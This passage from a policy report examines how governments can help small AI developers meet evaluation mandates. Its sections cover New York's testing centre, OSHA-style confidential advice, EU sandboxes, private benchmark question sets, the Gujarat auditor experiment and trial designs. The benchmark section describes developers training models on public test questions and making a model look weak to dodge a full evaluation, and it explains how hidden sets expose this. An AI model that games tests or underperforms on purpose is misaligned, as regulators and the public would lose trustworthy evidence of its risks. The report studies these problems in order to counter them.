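Unlike these programmes, New York's new testing centre builds the state's capacity to check developers and does not directly help developers comply. Governor Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University on 10 November 2026, saying the stakes were too high to take AI companies at their word. More than 80 scientists from across the state will contribute, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

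SUNY, the state university system, announced the centre in January with a $30 million gift from private donors and $25 million of its own for research facilities. The centre will also use the computers of Empire AI, a consortium with about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026). The interim directors are the computer scientists Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University.

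According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, the centre's scientists will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. Engadget notes that the centre can study only what companies make public. It could presumably test a chatbot that anyone can use, but not an unreleased model unless the developer agreed. The RAISE Act doesn't give the centre access before release, so its tests will mostly come too late to affect a launch.

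The centre could still make the law more effective. If its scientists repeat a company's published tests and get worse results, the state will have a reason to investigate. That would raise a developer's chance of being caught without making compliance easier. Such checks might help because, under New York City's hiring law, city officials missed nearly all the potential violations that state auditors later found.

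Small developers might benefit indirectly. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the centre will also train AI safety experts. Some of them may later work for small firms or sell testing services. If the centre publishes its tests, a small firm could run them on its own product. Both benefits would take years, and the centre's launch does not yet show how much of its work others will be able to reuse.

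### What the programmes have measured

The figures that these programmes and the researchers studying them have published measure quite different things.

| Programme | Main published evidence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | More than 240 contributors; Apollo and METR use it | Uptake, and some saving of work for specialists |
| Moonshot's testing guide | Comments from more than 60 companies | Interest |
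| Compliance checkers | About 344,000 visits to one tool in a month; coverage of 18 articles | Uptake, and the quality of the advice |
| Singapore's pilot | 17 matches and 17 case studies | Participation, and participants' accounts of better testing |
| UK financial sandbox | 15% more capital after entry | Funding |
| New York's centre | More than 80 scientists | The state's resources for checking |

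No row in the table measures compliance with an AI evaluation mandate, partly because most of the programmes operate where no mandate yet exists. Singapore's guide is voluntary, Britain has no general law requiring developers to evaluate their models, and the EU's high-risk duties haven't begun. Even a perfect study of Singapore's pilot couldn't have shown whether matching companies with testers turns evasion into compliance, because the companies had no evaluation mandate to evade or comply with.

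China is the exception because it has both a mandate and support, but Beijing measured how quickly companies filed rather than how many complied. The EU's high-risk rules may offer the next good opportunity to study whether support affects compliance. When the rules take effect, some firms will have had expert advice or a place in a regulatory sandbox and others won't, so regulators could compare the two groups' test reports and products. The comparison would be fair only if regulators assigned scarce places by lottery.

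## How can support be given without weakening the requirement?

A government adviser who helps small developers with their evaluations will sooner or later find a product that breaks the law. Reporting it may discourage other firms from asking for help, but keeping quiet means the government knows about a danger and does nothing. Officials face similar conflicts when they publish a test that developers can train on, let a firm pick its own assessor, or spend money on firms that would have complied anyway.

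### Advice in confidence, up to a point

OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, has run a free advice programme for employers alongside its inspections since 1975. State agencies send the consultants, mostly at federal expense. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, they made nearly 24,000 visits a year over the past decade, 98% of them to worksites with 250 or fewer employees. The National Law Review reports that the federal budget request for 2026 was about $60.5 million, with 19,869 visits expected. That is roughly $3,000 a visit.

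The consultants have their own managers. OSHA's regulation *Relationship to enforcement* bars them from giving inspectors an employer's name or file for use in enforcement, with a few exceptions. The most important cover employers that fail to remove an imminent danger or correct a serious hazard. Consultants have rarely had to refer such cases, perhaps a handful a year.

OSHA's *Consultation Policies and Procedures Manual Chapter 7* (2006) required a consultant who found a hazard, such as a saw without a guard, to set the shortest reasonable deadline for fixing it. In the meantime, the employer had to protect its workers in some other way and post a notice of the hazard where they could see it. Afterwards, it had to send proof that it had fixed the hazard. It could get more time only if it had made a genuine effort and something outside its control had caused the delay.

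Asking for advice gives an employer limited protection. OSHA delays routine inspections until the consultant's visit and its deadlines are over, but it sends an inspector at once if there is a death, a complaint or an imminent danger. The inspector can penalise the employer for a hazard that the consultant missed. If OSHA has independent reason to believe the employer left a serious hazard in place, created it again or lied, it can also demand the consultant's report.

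Employers have long worried about any weakening of this confidentiality. OSHA's *Consultation Agreements* (2000) describes objections to a rule that gave employees a part in the visits. Some commenters said its "enforcement tone" would put firms off, and others thought it would undermine confidentiality. OSHA adopted the rule anyway, and a visit doesn't go ahead if the employer refuses to let employees take part. Tens of thousands of visits a year suggest that most small firms tolerate the rule, but without comparable figures from before 2000, we can't tell how many it deterred.

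The EU's sandboxes put advice and enforcement much closer together.

| | OSHA consultation | EU AI sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Consultants whose managers are separate from the inspectors' | The national authority |
| What the enforcer learns | Normally nothing | What happens in the supervised trial |
| Relief from enforcement | Routine inspections wait | No fines for a firm that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith |
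| Value of the advice later | Doesn't bind an inspector | Authorities must take the final report into account |

The authority keeps its supervisory powers inside the sandbox, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*. It can suspend a trial if no measure would adequately reduce a significant risk, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024). In draft rules, the European Commission asks authorities to share what they learn from sandboxes while protecting confidential information, but a developer might still worry that officials will remember a bad result.

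Separation therefore makes it easier for a firm to be candid but makes the advice less useful as legal protection. The OSHA model suits a firm that wants help finding its own faults, while the sandbox suits one that mainly wants to know whether the regulator will accept its bias test. Nobody seems to have compared how many small developers each model attracts.

Confidentiality should be less dangerous in AI than in a factory. The unguarded saw can injure someone while the employer waits for a part, whereas an unreleased chatbot has no public users to harm. The chatbot may not have broken any rules either, because the AI Act's requirements and fines apply only once a system is on the market, as FARI, a research institute in Brussels, points out. This also makes the sandbox's protection from fines narrower than it sounds. An adviser could keep a failed test confidential before release and refer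 the firm only if it released the product with the serious fault still in it. The adviser would need an exception for imminent danger, because testing can itself cause damage, as it did with OpenAI's agents.

### Practice questions and hidden questions

Public tests are among the cheapest kinds of support, but a developer can train its model on the questions, and the model may then pass because it has memorised them. Even developers that forbid this struggle to keep test questions out of their enormous training datasets, according to MLCommons (2026), a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks. On BenchRisk, an independent framework, 26 benchmarks had a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity, meaning how well they stay useful over time. MLCommons reports that its own safety benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75.

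Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. They recommend keeping a test's questions private while publishing its design, including what it measures and the evidence that its scores mean something. The SAT, the American university admissions exam, already works this way. The US government's testing of face-recognition software largely does too, and it keeps its test data from the vendors.

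For AILuminate, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice set and a hidden official set. Each set has about 12,000 prompts per language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, and the two should be equally difficult. A developer can practise on its own, then take an online rehearsal with the official grading system, and then the official test.

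Comparing a chatbot's scores on matched practice and hidden question sets can also expose memorisation. Suppose it answers 96% of 200 practice questions safely but only 84% of 200 hidden ones. If the sets are equally hard and the answers are independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. A regulator could therefore support small developers by giving them the practice set, and keep a fairly short hidden set for enforcement.

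The hidden set takes work to maintain. Whenever a tester sends a question to a model on the developer's servers, the developer has an opportunity to record it. MLCommons lists what a lasting test needs:

- reserve questions, and statistics that show when an old one has stopped telling good models from bad
- a steady supply of varied new questions from qualified writers
- people to judge the answers that automated graders can't
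- agreements with model providers, whose abuse filters would otherwise react to thousands of harmful prompts

Keeping tests secret also creates problems. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that writes private tests and also sells advice might shape the tests to suit its clients. A small developer that fails a secret test also learns little about what to fix. It should at least get its results broken down by type of harm, along with practice questions similar to those on the test. If it then trains the model to refuse that whole type of request, it has made the kind of improvement the test is meant to encourage.

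Encryption may solve part of the problem. In August 2026 Google announced a pilot in which it couldn't see the testers' questions and the testers couldn't see its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how a sealed computing environment ran confidential tests on a Gemini Flash Lite model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons were among the partners. This is Google's account of its own pilot. A start-up would need somebody else to provide the equipment, and a public body could reasonably do that as a form of support, because it would make the test cheaper to take and harder to cheat.

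### Who should choose and pay the assessor?

An assessor who wants to be rehired has a reason to please the client. The best evidence on how to change that comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

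Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and take samples. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The system had safeguards on paper, such as a limit of three consecutive years with the same client and the loss of certification for false reports.

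The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool, which they had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
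4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old audit system to see how honest its audits were. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

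| Outcome | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that submitted an audit, first year | 74% | 70% |
| Plants that submitted an audit, second year | 64% | 70% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Readings truly within the limit, about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% |
| Average pollution at that point | – | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

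False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The plants then polluted less, and most of the drop was in water pollution. The estimated drop depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the highest readings are capped. The small rise in the share of readings within the limit could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of its actions against readings over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

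Neither difference in the table is statistically significant, so the table doesn't show that the new system made plants more likely to submit an audit. Honest assessors can make submitted reports more accurate, but someone still has to pursue the firms that submit nothing.

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four parts separately. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, though this comparison wasn't randomised. They doubt that higher fees alone would have changed much, because an unsupervised auditor could keep the money. They tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300. They also caution that auditors and re-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period.

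The experiment strongly supports paying AI assessors from a central fund, perhaps one that developers finance in proportion to their revenue. The twelve-person hiring firm could then afford an assessment but couldn't shop around for a lenient assessor. The FRONTIER Act's ban on fees that depend on the findings would only partly solve the problem, because the developer would still choose the auditor.

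A regulator could easily re-check a bias test with a fixed formula if it had the same version of the product and the same data. But two competent teams could honestly disagree about a test for dangerous capabilities, so an accuracy bonus might reward assessors for agreeing with the re-checker. Randomly reassigning assessors every year could also waste effort when an assessor needs months to understand a system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

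### Regulators who grow too close, and grants that change nothing

An official who has spent six months helping a start-up design its test may find it hard to declare the test inadequate. May and Winter found signs of capture in Danish farm inspection, and a sandbox creates similar conditions. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), however, lists better policy among the benefits of sandboxes, because regulators learn from the firms. It also relays a World Bank warning that paperwork and limited resources could outweigh the gains. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) leaves open whether sandboxes can deliver both innovation and safety.

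The European Commission's *Article 58* requires admission to the EU's sandboxes to be open to every eligible provider on transparent and fair criteria. That makes favouritism in admission harder, but it can't prevent leniency later. OSHA's separation of staff is a better model for that. A regulator could have one team advise and another decide, then have outsiders retest a sample of products from firms that had help and firms that didn't. If products from the firms that had help kept passing official reviews but failing the outside retests, the regulator would probably be treating those firms too leniently.

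Support can also go to firms that don't need it. Suppose a law covers 200 small developers, and 100 of them would comply without help. Giving all 200 a $30,000 grant costs $6 million. If compliance rises from 50% to 65%, 30 more firms comply, at a cost of $200,000 each. If officials knew in advance that all 30 would be among the 100 smallest firms, they could give grants only to those 100 and halve the cost per additional compliant firm.

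OSHA's consultants give priority to smaller employers in dangerous industries. Stafford's results on hazardous waste support that approach, since help was linked to better compliance among small producers but not large ones. An AI programme could put first-time filers without testing staff ahead of companies that have filed before.

Weak evidence also makes support easy to cut. The 2026 budget request proposed ending a separate $12.8 million safety-training grant programme, and OSHA cited limited evidence of success.

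### Exempt small developers, or help them?

A government could avoid most of these problems by exempting small developers from the law, as California and New York largely do. An exemption costs the government nothing, spares small firms an expense that burdens them far more than their large competitors, and frees scarce assessors to work on the systems that most people use. Even well-designed support would take up much of a small team's time.

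The case against exemption is that a firm's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do. Edwards and Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the frontier by about four months. A start-up with no sales could therefore use one to offer a product in September with roughly the abilities the best systems had in May. It could also retrain the model in ways that weaken its safeguards.

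Exemptions also let firms dispute whether the requirement applies to them. Gujarat excused plants that released less than a certain amount of waste water, and plants that sent in no audit usually claimed that they weren't covered. Some may have been right, but a regulator has to investigate each claim to find out, which uses up some of the effort that the exemption was meant to save.

One compromise is to base the requirement on risk instead of size. The hiring firm would run a standard bias test because its software affects people's jobs. A hobbyist who built a recipe chatbot on a model that had already passed evaluation might only need to register it. A tiny company that retrained a powerful open-weight model to write attack code would need a full evaluation and would get public help to carry it out.

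Officials can't always tell how risky a system is before somebody tests it, so they would need a cheap screening test. In a hypothetical group of 500 small developers, ten have a dangerous model. A screening test costs $2,000 and a full evaluation costs $150,000. If the screen catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 25 others, screening everyone and fully evaluating the 34 costs $6.1 million, compared with $75 million for 500 full evaluations, but nobody would examine the tenth dangerous model further. The screen would also need hidden questions, because a developer could avoid the full evaluation by making its model look weak.

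When a product can do only limited harm, the savings make it better to exempt small companies or require very little of them. When one bad release could be catastrophic, a company's small size is a poor reason to exempt it from the test, and public funding for the evaluation is easier to justify.

### Finding out whether support works

Governments rarely have enough advisers to help every firm at once, so they have a fair reason to choose at random who gets help first. An agency could list the firms that a new law covers, offer help to a random half, and offer it to the rest six months later. Just before the second group is offered help, an independent team would test every firm's released product with questions the firms haven't seen. The agency shouldn't rely on the firms' own reports, because help with writing reports could improve the reports without improving the products.

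The number of firms needed depends mostly on how large an effect the agency hopes to detect. If p₁ is the compliance rate without help and p₂ the rate with it, the number in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 7.84 comes from the conventions that a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. For a rise from 50% to 65%, the formula gives 166 firms, and a slightly more exact version gives 170.

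| Compliance without help | Compliance with help | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | About 390 |
| 50% | 65% | About 170 |
| 50% | 70% | About 95 |

These figures are based on every firm accepting the offer. If only 60% do, and help raises compliance by 15 points among those that accept, the difference between the two groups shrinks to 9 points and the trial needs about 480 firms in each. The agency should still compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. Comparing only the firms that accepted would bring back the selection problem the lottery was supposed to remove.

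Researchers must also count firms that withdraw their product. Suppose that among 170 firms with help, 110 comply and 10 withdraw, while among 170 without it, 85 comply and 40 withdraw. Compliance among all firms is then 65% with help and 50% without. If the researchers left out the firms that withdrew, the rates would be 69% and 65%, and they would miss the main benefit of the help, which was to keep firms in the market.

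The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois cover too few developers for such a trial. If five of ten companies received help and five of the ten complied, chance alone would split the compliant companies four to one or wider between the helped and unhelped groups about one time in five, even if the help made no difference.

Filing systems with hundreds of applicants are large enough for such a trial. At China's pace of about 30 model filings a month in early 2026, a national trial that enrolled firms when they first applied could reach 340 firms in about eleven months. The EU's high-risk rules may offer another chance from December 2027, if regulators plan the lottery before they give out the help.

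With enough firms, an agency could also vary enforcement by sending a random half of each group a credible warning of inspection. That would show whether help works without an explicit threat, which the studies of workplaces, waste and tax couldn't. Detecting whether the warning changes the effect of help by 15 points would take nearly 1,400 firms in total, about four times as many as detecting a 15-point effect of help alone.
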